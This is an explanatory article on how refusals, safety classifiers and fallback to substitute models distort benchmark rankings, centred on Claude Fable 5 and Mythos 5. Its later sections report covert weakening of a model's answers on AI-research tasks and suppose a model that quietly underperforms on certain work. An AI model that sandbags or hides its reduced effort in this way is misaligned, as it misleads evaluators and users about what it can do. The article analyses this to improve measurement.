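# How refusals and safety training affect the benchmark rankings of language models

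## What refusals are and how they reach a leaderboard

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request. The companies that build these models compete partly through leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by test scores or user votes. The companies also train their models to turn down requests for help with weapons or malware, and some add filters that block such requests before an answer appears. A refusal is a response, by the model or a filter, that declines a request on safety or policy grounds.

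Restrictions affect rankings when a test includes questions they block. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score models, often include advanced biology, chemistry and computer security, which developers restrict because the knowledge can do harm. A model that refuses a question usually gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 placed second on one set of graduate-level science questions when a weaker model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 94th when each refusal counted as a failure.

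### Refusal, abstention and over-refusal

Models also decline to answer when they lack the information they need. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish this behavior, which they call abstention, from safety refusal. In a safety refusal, the model declines for safety reasons even when it could comply. In an abstention, it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, perhaps because the evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise.

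A model that is asked for a program to encrypt strangers' files for ransom, and replies that it will not help, has refused. It may well be able to write the program, so the refusal shows its policy and very little about its ability. A model abstains if a user pastes in a news story and asks for a company's revenue, which the story never gives, and it replies that the figure isn't there. A test of factual reliability has good reason to reward that reply.

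Researchers do not use "refusal" and "abstention" consistently. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including one made because of potential harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) instead calls all such cases refusals and divides them into "should not" and "cannot". The inconsistency extends to benchmark papers. *JMed48k* (2026), which presents a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, reports that when images were removed from some questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 models sometimes returned an empty answer with a note that the figure was missing. It calls these replies refusals, but under the narrower definition of refusal they are abstentions. Comparing published refusal rates therefore requires checking how each paper defines the term.

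Over-refusal means refusing a harmless or legitimate request. What counts as harmless depends on whether one judges the task or the text it involves. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) judges the task, so it counts refusing a benign task as over-refusal, however sensitive the content. On this view, a model that will not translate a threatening letter has over-refused, because translation is benign. Refusals are also hard to count because some are indirect, offering alternative suggestions without answering the question. The study used another model to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. A script that searches for "I can't help with that" would miss the indirect ones.

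### Where a restriction can sit

A developer can restrict a model at several stages, from the training data to the output the user sees. These restrictions differ mainly in whether they change the weights, the learned numbers that encode the model's abilities.

| Layer | What the developer does | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Removes text on dangerous subjects before training | The model learns less of the subject, or none |
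| Safety training | Trains the model further so that it declines or redirects harmful requests | Changes them |
| System prompt | Places standing instructions ahead of the conversation | None |
| Safeguard classifier | Runs a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them | None |
| Fallback | Sends a blocked request to another, usually weaker, model that answers instead | None |

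One product can combine several of these. In the system card (the technical and safety disclosure) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) describes deduplicating and classifying its training data, but does not specify in its account of the data whether the filtering removed dangerous material. The company then trained the model further toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Testing found some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely addressed these by rewriting the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai, and left the fix in training for later models. Testers who reach the model through the developer interface do not get the chat site's system prompt, so they measure a slightly different product.

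Classifiers and fallback did most of the work that showed up on leaderboards in 2026.

### What happened to a flagged request to Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with safeguards lifted in some areas. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with additional classifiers, which Anthropic described in its launch post as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic tuned them cautiously, accepting that they would catch harmless requests. Most questions about biology and chemistry triggered them, but Anthropic reported that they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

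The classifiers could flag a request before Fable 5 produced any output or partway through its answer. The next step depended on how the request was sent.

In Anthropic's apps, the request went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. The same happened in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, which some testers used to run benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Claude Code recorded the switch in a log event outside the answer text, so a tester had to search the logs to learn which model had done the task.

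In the API, the developer interface most testers use, the default was a block. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* shows that the API returned an ordinary response with an HTTP success code, no content, a stop reason of "refusal", a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a one-sentence explanation. Because nothing in the response registers as an error, a benchmark script that does not read the stop reason will receive an empty answer and mark it wrong.

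Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, distinguish these classifier blocks from refusals by the model itself. They write that both carry the same stop reason and that the category identifies the classifier that acted. The category can be empty, and then a tester cannot tell from it whether a classifier or the model declined.

A developer could also ask for server-side fallback by naming a substitute model in the request. When Fable 5's classifiers declined, Anthropic's servers ran the same request on the substitute and returned one response that named the model that had answered. Several conditions applied, and each can change a benchmark result:

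- The developer had to set the fallback on every single request. No account-wide switch existed, and a call that omitted the setting returned a refusal.
- The setting did not work on Anthropic's batch interface, or on the cloud platforms of Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Foundry, where developers had to handle the retry in their own code.
- If the substitute model was overloaded or had hit its rate limit, the refusal came back after all.
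- Once a conversation had fallen back, later requests in it could go straight to the substitute for about an hour. One flag early in a long task could therefore hand much of the remaining work to Opus 4.8.

One restriction did not follow this pattern at first. When a request concerned building cutting-edge AI systems, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers responded angrily and that the company estimated the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch, reported that the methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic apologised and within two days had changed the safeguard to a visible fallback. Hidden weakening is the worst design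 for measurement, because a tester sees only a poor answer and cannot count it as a restriction.

The routing has kept changing. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology, chemistry and AI development, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning are now blocked, with no fallback. The classifiers also read files, stored memory and web search results, so a page that the model fetches mid-task can trigger one. The current edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows that by late November 2026 classifier refusals also occurred on the company's Opus models and on the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A score for any of these models therefore depends on when the model was tested and how it was configured.

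### How a refusal enters each kind of leaderboard

The simplest leaderboards use automatically graded tests. Each question has a known answer or a set of checks, a program or a grading model marks the response, and the score is the share of questions passed. The tester must decide how to score refusals. *JMed48k* counts them as incorrect answers, along with unreadable output and failed calls. Its researchers chose this so that every model faces the same number of questions and none can raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests how well models carry out the stages of a simulated break-in to a computer system, reran any task that a model had refused on safety grounds and did not count the refusal as a failure of capability. Models refused in only 6 of 648 runs of the stages that produce attack code, so the choice hardly affected the results. It would largely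 determine the score of a model whose classifiers block nearly every question in a subject.

Other leaderboards rank models by human votes. On the best-known, Arena, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the user picks the better response, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. In its basic form each model *i* has a strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that A beats B is

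P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B).

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win 75% of their battles, and the fitting procedure finds the strengths that best match all the votes. The formula has no term for refusals. The voter sees a refusal as one of the two responses, and if they prefer the other, the refusal counts as an ordinary loss. A voter may also prefer a polite refusal to a bad answer. A model's refusal penalty is the fall in its win rate caused by its refusals, and it depends on what people ask and how they feel about being turned down.

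A developer may also adjust its filters during the weeks in which votes accumulate. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Fable 5 joined five boards on 10 June 2026 and the search board on 15 June. On 12 July, Arena limited the model's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards to votes cast from 1 July onward. The entry gives no reason for the limit, but Anthropic had withdrawn the model after its launch and later restored it.

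An index combines many tests into one number. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a prominent one, the Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, which has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. How much a refusal lowers the score depends on the evaluation. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions, makes up 10% of the index, so refusing one question lowers the score by at most 0.01 points out of 100. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% but has only 70 tasks, so each is worth about 0.21 points, roughly twenty times as much. Nineteen of those tasks are in the life sciences. If a classifier blocked all 19, a model that would otherwise have solved them could lose up to 4 points.

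A non-answer can help a model in one part of an index and hurt it in another. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, contributes two scores to the total, one for accuracy and one for how often a model avoids false answers. An unanswered question adds nothing to accuracy, but it doesn't count as a false answer either.

Artificial Analysis notes that questions blocked by every available interface may lower a model's score, but calls the effect immaterial. That claim is easier to accept when a substitute model answers the blocked questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 at its launch with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, so the published score reflects both models. Fallback occurred on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions.

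### Hidden capability and lost capability

When a restricted model scores low, the restriction may be blocking an ability the model still has, or the model may have lost the ability. The score alone doesn't show which is true, and each possibility requires different evidence.

Classifiers, fallback and system prompts hide a model's capability without changing its weights, so removing them brings the capability back. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an unusually clear example because the public product, Fable 5, and the restricted one, Mythos 5, run on the same weights. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, with fallback switched off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while the company said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model. Comparing two models that differ only in their safeguards directly measures how much capability the safeguards withhold.

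The effects of safety training are harder to measure because it changes the model's weights. The training may only teach a model to decline, in which case the model still has the knowledge, a possibility that the definition in Lim and colleagues allows. It may also make the model worse at things no one meant to restrict, such as arithmetic or ordinary programming. Researchers call that loss the alignment tax. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 cannot reveal it, since both went through the same training. Detecting it requires versions of a model from before and after safety training. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions with and without what it calls harmlessness training, but the public gets only the finished product. The effects of filtering training data are similarly hard to measure, since that requires a second model trained on the unfiltered text.

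The capability a reader should care about depends on the decision they are making. A hospital choosing a model for biology research needs to know how it performs with the classifiers running, while a government worried about stolen weights needs to know what the model can do without them. In its system card, Anthropic used Mythos 5 to show underlying capability and Fable 5 to show what the public would get.

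## How to score a question the model refuses

A model with safeguards will probably leave some benchmark questions unanswered. The tester can count them as failures, pass them to another model, or leave them out of the score. The same model can rank near the top or near the bottom depending on this choice, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the tester used.

### Strict, fallback and answered-only scores

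Let *r* be the share of questions the model refuses, *a* its accuracy on the questions it answers, and *b* the fallback model's accuracy on the refused ones.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | (1 − *r*)*a* | What a user gets from the tested model alone, restrictions included |
| Fallback | (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb* | What a user gets from the two models together |
| Answered-only | *a* | How well the tested model does on the questions it does not refuse |

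Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 72 of the other 80 right. Its strict score is 72% and its answered-only score is 90%. If a fallback model gets 15 of the 20 refused questions right, the fallback score is 87%.

The gap between the fallback score and the strict score is *rb*. Since *b* cannot be more than 1, the gap is a lower bound on the share of questions the model refused, and a reader can calculate it from the two scores without seeing the logs. A small gap may mean that the model refused few questions, or that the fallback model failed most of the ones it received.

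Without restrictions, the model's accuracy would be (1 − *r*)*a* + *rc*, where *c* is the accuracy it would have had on the refused questions. None of these scores measures that figure. An outside tester cannot observe *c*, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so unrestricted accuracy lies between the strict score and the strict score plus *r*, or between 72% and 92% in the example. A developer can narrow that range by running the model without its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

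Testers sometimes pick a convention without meaning to. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation tool Inspect, warns that a refused task normally goes on to scoring and typically gets zero, which looks the same as a genuine failure and produces a strict score. Inspect can also treat each refusal as an error, and if the tester then averages only the tasks that received a score, the result is answered-only. A home-made script can have the same effect. In a small test of Fable 5 by seconds0, an individual tester, Claude Code reported blocked questions as errors, and a script that discards failed calls would drop them from the average.

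### Why the answered-only score is biased

The answered-only score, which leaves out refused questions, can overstate or understate a model's ability. It differs from unrestricted accuracy by *r*(*a* − *c*), where *r* is the share of questions refused, *a* is the answered-only score, and *c* is the accuracy the model would have had on the refused questions. The two are equal if the refused questions are a random sample of the test, since the model would then have done equally well on them. The answered-only score is too high if the model would have done worse on the refused questions than on those it answered, and too low if it would have done better.

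Fable 5's refusals were far from random, because the classifiers reacted to subject matter, even when it was harmless. When seconds0 drew 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, the blocked ones included a college medicine question about how long the body takes to rebuild phosphocreatine, a muscle fuel, after hard exercise. On a science exam, a score that counts only answered questions would therefore give more weight to physics.

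Refusals also make models hard to compare, because two models that refuse different questions have in effect taken different tests. One remedy is to compare them only on questions that both answered. The software company Tessl did this when it tested Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 on everyday tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to complete a job in many steps. On the 917 tasks that both completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. This comparison left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished.

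Counting those 26 as zeros lowers Fable 5's average to 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then score higher unless it had averaged below about 32 on the same tasks, which seems unlikely given its scores elsewhere. A refusal rate under 3% was enough to reverse the order because the two models were so close. Readers can work this out only because Tessl disclosed the exclusion. Using only shared questions also means that the model that refuses most determines which questions every other model is tested on.

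### How outside testers scored Fable 5 in June 2026

Artificial Analysis used the fallback convention and placed Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9, nearly 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Subtracting the 8% of tasks that Opus 4.8 took over does not give a strict score, because the index weights whole evaluations, and some have many more tasks than others.

The calculation does work for a single exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with 9% of questions falling back to Opus 4.8. On its own, Opus 4.8 scored more than 7 points lower, or at most about 46%. If it did equally well on the questions it took over, it contributed about 4 points, and Fable 5's strict score would be about 49%, still ahead. If it answered all of them correctly, the strict score would be 44% and the lead would probably be gone. The lead therefore looks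 fairly safe, but smaller than the published one.

Refusal rates also varied a good deal between tests, so the model's average rate is a poor guide to its rate on any particular benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a separate post about GDPval-AA, the company's benchmark of real-world office work, reports fallback on only 2% of tasks.

The testing company Vals AI published Claude Fable 5's scores under both conventions. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused so often, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that the company reran refused tasks on Opus 4.8. With this fallback, Fable 5 led the overall Vals Index. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the index score as 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to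 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

#### Working out the GPQA refusals

The two GPQA scores contain more information than either does alone:

1. The gap is 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points, which equals *rb*. Opus 4.8 cannot have been more than 100% accurate, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions.
2. The strict score equals (1 − *r*)*a*. Fable 5 cannot have been more than 100% accurate either, so it answered at least 55.56% of the questions and refused at most 44.4%.
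3. If Opus 4.8 got 92% of the refused questions right, then *r* = 37.62 / 92, or about 41%.
4. Fable 5 then answered about 59% of the test, and its accuracy on that part was 55.56 / 59.1, or about 94%.

Even at the lower limit for *r*, Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered was 89%. The 94th place is therefore a poor measure of how much science the model knows. It matters to a developer who plans to send science questions through the API with no fallback, because about four in ten would go unanswered. The second place is flawed too, because Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the answers behind it. Ranks also go out of date quickly. Vals AI later listed the same 93.18% score as tenth of 138 models.

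The overall index moved by only 0.22 points. Vals AI noted that fallback mainly affected GPQA, MMLU Pro, MMMU and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. A reader who checked only the index could easily conclude that refusals made no difference.

#### Reconciling the figures for Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on long professional tasks, such as parsing company filings or designing mechanical parts. Fable 5 ran inside Claude Code, with its automatic fallback to Opus 4.8. In the main results table, Fable 5 got full marks on 22.0% of tasks, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

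*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, and that it refused about 35% of all tasks. These figures are inconsistent with a combined pass rate of 22.0%. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the combined rate should be 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% would require only about 15% to have been diverted.

The task counts can be worked out from the rounded percentages, because an agent passes a whole number of tasks. The article also gives pass rates of 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8, apparently on the tasks Fable 5 did alone. If there were 101 of those tasks, 23 passes for Fable 5, 24 for GPT-5.5 and 16 for Opus 4.8 would match the reported percentages. The public test set has 152 tasks, which would leave 51 diverted, and nine passes out of 51 is the reported 17.6%.

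In this reconstruction, the safeguards diverted 34% of tasks, close to the reported 35%, and the combined pass rate was 32 out of 152, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% is probably an average over repeated runs. In the table, Fable 5 passed 20.9% of one group of 55 tasks, or eleven and a half tasks, which is impossible in a single run. So the 35% appears to be correct, and the mismatch comes from comparing one run's breakdown with an average over several.

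Counting only the 23 of 152 tasks that Fable 5 passed without help gives a strict score of 15.1%, which neither source reports. Fable 5 would then fall from third to tenth among the 16 combinations of model and agent software in the main comparison, just below Opus 4.8.

Other models' results on the diverted tasks give a rough check on whether the answered-only score was biased. GPT-5.5 passed 12 or 13 of the 51 diverted tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 8, calculated by subtracting each model's passes on the other 101 tasks from its overall total. Both pass rates are almost the same as on the other tasks, so the diverted tasks were about as hard as the rest. That makes 22.8% a reasonable estimate of what Fable 5 would have scored without diversions, which is still below GPT-5.5's 24.0%. This evidence is weak, because a single pass shifts the rate on 51 tasks by 2 points, but it gives no sign that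 the safeguards kept Fable 5 out of first place.

#### ProgramBench and ARC Prize

ProgramBench, a difficult coding benchmark, is the extreme case. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 topped the ranking although its safeguards stopped it on every task. This account is second-hand, but a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also shows a fallback rate of 100%. When *r* equals 1, the strict score is zero, the answered-only score is undefined, and the fallback score is *b*. Fable 5's entry measured Opus 4.8, or perhaps Opus 4.8 finishing work that Fable 5 had begun.

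ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because of data retention, not refusals. It keeps some of its tasks private and requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain data, but Anthropic was storing all Fable 5 prompts and outputs for 30 days. A model's absence from a leaderboard therefore shouldn't be read as a poor result. Fable 5 did eventually get a score on ARC-AGI-3, judging by The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

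### When the refusal comes partway through

The formulas assume that the model either answers a question or refuses it. That works for exams, but an agent can work on a task for an hour and trigger a safety classifier near the end.

When the biology software company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, the majority of refusals on most of its benchmarks came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (word fragments). In 40% of these cases it had opened a biological data file, so the file's contents, rather than the user's request, may have triggered the block.

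A classifier is more likely to stop a long task because the task has more steps. If the classifier had a 2% chance of stopping the model at each step, and the steps were independent, it would stop 64% of 50-step tasks. Answered-only scores would then be based disproportionately on short tasks, which may also be easier.

For agent tasks, Vals AI's strict score counts any task that involved the fallback model as a failure, even if the tested model did most of the work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to separate the tested model's results from those of the fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, on two benchmarks.

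| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Strict | Fallback | Answered-only | Pass rate on tasks with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 69.6% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% | 16.4% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the published figures. On SRE Bench, for example, Fable 5.1's strict score of 10.69% means it passed 28 of 262 tasks. It handled 67 tasks alone, so it passed 28 of those 67. Its score could be about 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on the convention.

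The flagged tasks may have been harder, and taking over a half-finished job may itself be a handicap, so the results don't show that Fable 5.1 is two and a half times as capable as its substitutes. Running the substitutes alone on the same 195 tasks would help separate these explanations.

Technical settings can also change the score. According to Anthropic's developer guide, when a classifier stops Fable 5 mid-answer, the substitute model continues from the partial text if the tester is streaming the response (receiving text as the model produces it). Otherwise, the substitute starts again. A run with fallback switched on can still contain refusals, because Anthropic returns a refusal if the model had already used a tool on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, in the same request.

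A script that counts fallbacks by the usual marker of a switch will underestimate *r*, because later turns that go straight to the substitute lack that marker. UK AISI built Inspect to record these turns too, and to total the fallbacks for each task. Inspect can also retry a refused step, which may raise a strict score without any change in the model. When a substitute answers, the API no longer reports which kind of classifier blocked the original request, and the tester cannot recover that information.

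Finally, a model's safeguards can change after its release. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July with a new classifier, and Mercor, which had tested the original release, ran its benchmarks again. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, the score fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging with system logs and similar data, where the score dropped by 19 points. On APEX-Agents, a test of other professional work, the score barely changed. Fable 5 still led APEX-SWE, but a table that mixed June and July results would have listed two versions with different safeguards under the same name.

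### Restrictions that leave no refusal to count

All three conventions require the tester to know which questions the model refused. Anthropic briefly placed hidden limits on Fable 5's help with AI development, which made that impossible.

Suppose the developer secretly weakens the model on a share *h* of the tasks, and its accuracy on them falls from *a* to *d*. The measured score is then (1 − *h*)*a* + *hd*, which has the same form as a fallback score. But the tester sees an answer to every question and records *r* = 0, so the strict, fallback and answered-only scores are identical, and all are too low by *h*(*a* − *d*).

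How much this matters depends on the benchmark. At the 0.03% of traffic that Goldman reported, a general test with the same mix of requests would lose at most 0.03 points. A test made up of AI research tasks could lose far more, because *h* might be close to 1. One such test is Vals AI's RSI Index, which gives models five tasks in developing language models without human help. Vals AI ranked Fable 5.1 first on it in September. A tester who had given Fable 5 those tasks while the hidden limits were active might have concluded that it was a poor AI researcher, and would have found no evidence to the contrary in the logs. The same result would have misled a government using the test to judge how soon AI could speed up its own development.

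In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because invisible safeguards can be aimed more narrowly and so catch few harmless requests. It said visible ones are easier for users to work around and so have to cover more requests. Anthropic nonetheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". After reversing it, the company gave these refusals their own category in the API, "frontier_llm", and warned that harmless machine-learning work could trigger it.

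The change may well have lowered Fable 5's strict scores on ordinary machine-learning questions, since a wider classifier blocks more of them. It still improved measurement, because a tester can count those refusals and correct for them.

A model could also hold back without its developer intending it. Training might leave it reluctant to help with some kind of work, and it might give poor answers instead of refusing. Suppose it could solve 20% of a set of coding tasks but solved only 15% when the tester presented them as that kind of work. It would lose a quarter of its score, and the result would look like ordinary failure.

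Counting refusals would not reveal the problem, because the model attempts every task. A tester could look for it by running the same tasks under two different descriptions and comparing the scores. Using two sets of similar tasks would be a weaker check, because one set might be harder.

Such a habit would also be harder to undo than the limits on Fable 5, which Anthropic had added deliberately and could replace. A habit learned in training is part of the model's weights, so the developer would have no separate safeguard to switch off to get a second, unrestricted score.

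## Comparing the same model with and without safeguards

Fable 5's classifiers are separate from its weights, so Anthropic could switch them off and test the same model without them. It published scores for both versions in June 2026 and again in September. A same-weights pair, meaning two versions of a model that differ only in their safeguards, gives the most direct measure of how much safeguards lower a model's ranking.

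### What the comparison isolates

Models from different companies differ in size, training data, training methods and much else, so if the more restricted of two models scores lower, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from its restrictions. Testing the same weights with and without safeguards removes that problem. If the tester also keeps the tasks, agent software and computing budget the same, only the safeguards and chance can make the scores differ.

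The pair also reveals something about *c*, the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it refused, which outside testers cannot observe. As before, *r* is the share of questions refused and *b* is the fallback model's accuracy on them. Both versions should do equally well on the remaining questions, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the refused ones:

score without safeguards − fallback score = *r*(*c* − *b*)

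score without safeguards − strict score = *rc*

When blocked requests fall back to a substitute model, safeguards lower the score substantially only if they intervene often and the substitute is much worse at the tasks it receives. A classifier could block a third of a test without lowering the score if the substitute did just as well on those tasks.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Comparing them cannot measure the effects of safety training, which both versions share. Mythos is also not always free of safeguards. If some safeguards ran during both tests, the gap between the scores leaves out their effect.

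Comparing ranks takes more care than comparing scores. Ranking Mythos against rival companies' public products shows where Anthropic's model would stand if only Anthropic dropped its safeguards. If the rivals' filters also lower their scores, the order could be different if no model had safeguards.

### The June 2026 scores for version 5

In its June system card, Anthropic gave scores for both versions on four of the tests in its summary table. Two are SWE-bench tests, which ask a model to fix problems in real software projects. The other two are Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, and OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer.

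| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Gap (points) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 | 88.6% | not given |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 83.4% | 78.7% |

On three of the four tests, the safeguards barely lowered the model's score. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and Anthropic averaged five trials of each. With that many trials, the gap between the two versions has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 0.6 points, so a gap of 0.5 points could easily be luck.

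On Terminal-Bench 2.1, by contrast, the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished the work. Only those trials could lose points to the safeguards, so an overall loss of 3.7 points means their pass rate fell by about 18 points (3.7 / 0.209). If Mythos 5 would have passed 88% of them, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together passed about 70%.

That loss is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 alone trailed Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the whole test. If the interrupted trials had each lost 5.3 points, the overall gap would have been 1.1 points. The classifiers may have flagged tasks where Mythos 5 has an unusually large advantage, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to take over half-finished work.

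Chance is also a plausible explanation for the 3.7-point gap. Anthropic ran 445 trials of Mythos 5 and probably the same number of Fable 5, since 93 interruptions in 445 trials would give Fable 5's interruption rate of 20.9%. If so, the gap has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and one standard error either way gives a loss of 7 to 29 points per interrupted trial.

#### What happened to the ranking

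GPT-5.5's best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 83.4%, using OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. Mythos 5 scored 4.6 points higher and Fable 5 scored 0.9 points higher, so the safeguards removed most of Anthropic's lead.

Fable 5's lead of 0.9 points is too small to rely on. Anthropic also ran GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, the agent software it used for its own models, and measured 83%. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, measured 81% with the same software and reasoning setting. These two results for the same model differ by more than twice Fable 5's lead.

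Fable 5 ranked first with a substitute, but strict scoring would have placed it third at best. It completed only 79.1% of its trials without interruption, so its strict score could not have been higher than that, which is below both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 score also gives a lower limit. Even if Mythos 5 had passed every trial of the interrupted kind, those would account for only 20.9 of its 88.0 points. The other 67.1 must have come from trials that the classifiers did not interrupt, so Fable 5's strict score would have been between about 67% and 79%.

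Few users would have been interrupted this often, since Anthropic put the average at under 5% of sessions. A session and a benchmark trial are different units, but Terminal-Bench clearly contains far more of the work that the classifiers are designed to flag than ordinary use does. The 3.7-point gap would therefore be a poor estimate of what an accountant loses by using Fable 5, and a security engineer could lose much more.

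#### Subjects without a published pair

The published pairs leave out the subjects where the classifiers intervened most. For ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled version, Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score because the cyber classifiers block the basic task. Mythos 5 scored 84–93% and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%. If Opus 4.8 handled the whole task as the fallback, the safeguards would lower the score by about 5 points. Without fallback, they would reduce it to zero. The card's biology results likewise cover only Mythos 5.

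An outside tester's results can sometimes supply the missing score. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond, and Vals AI reported 93.18% for Fable 5 with fallback and 55.56% under strict scoring. By these figures, the safeguards lower the score by about 1 point with fallback and 38.5 points without it.

The larger number equals *rc*. If Fable 5 refused 41% of the questions, as estimated earlier, *c* is about 94%. Mythos 5 would apparently have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest, so the classifiers hid knowledge that the model had.

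Comparing scores from two testers is less reliable when the difference is small. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 59.0% without tools, while Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 53%. Differences in test setup, rather than safeguards, could account for about 4 of those 6 points, because Opus 4.8, which Fable 5's classifiers did not affect, scored 49.8% in Anthropic's test and at most about 46% in Artificial Analysis's.

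### What the July 2026 reruns add

Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier but the same name and, as far as outsiders could tell, the same weights as in June. Testers who had June results could make another kind of comparison by rerunning their benchmarks to see how the new classifier changed the model's scores.

The largest drop was on BridgeBench, where Fable 5 fell from 86.2 to 25.9 in a rerun. The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the rerun showed that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

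The size of the drop makes that explanation doubtful as a full account. Suppose BridgeBench scores each task from 0 to 100 and averages the results:

1. The average fell by 60.3 points. A single task can lose at most 100, so at least 60% of the tasks must have lost points.
2. If Opus 4.8 took over those tasks, its average on them can have been no higher than about 30. Anything higher would leave the overall score above 25.9.
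3. To reach even 30, Fable 5 must have scored close to 100 on the same tasks in June.

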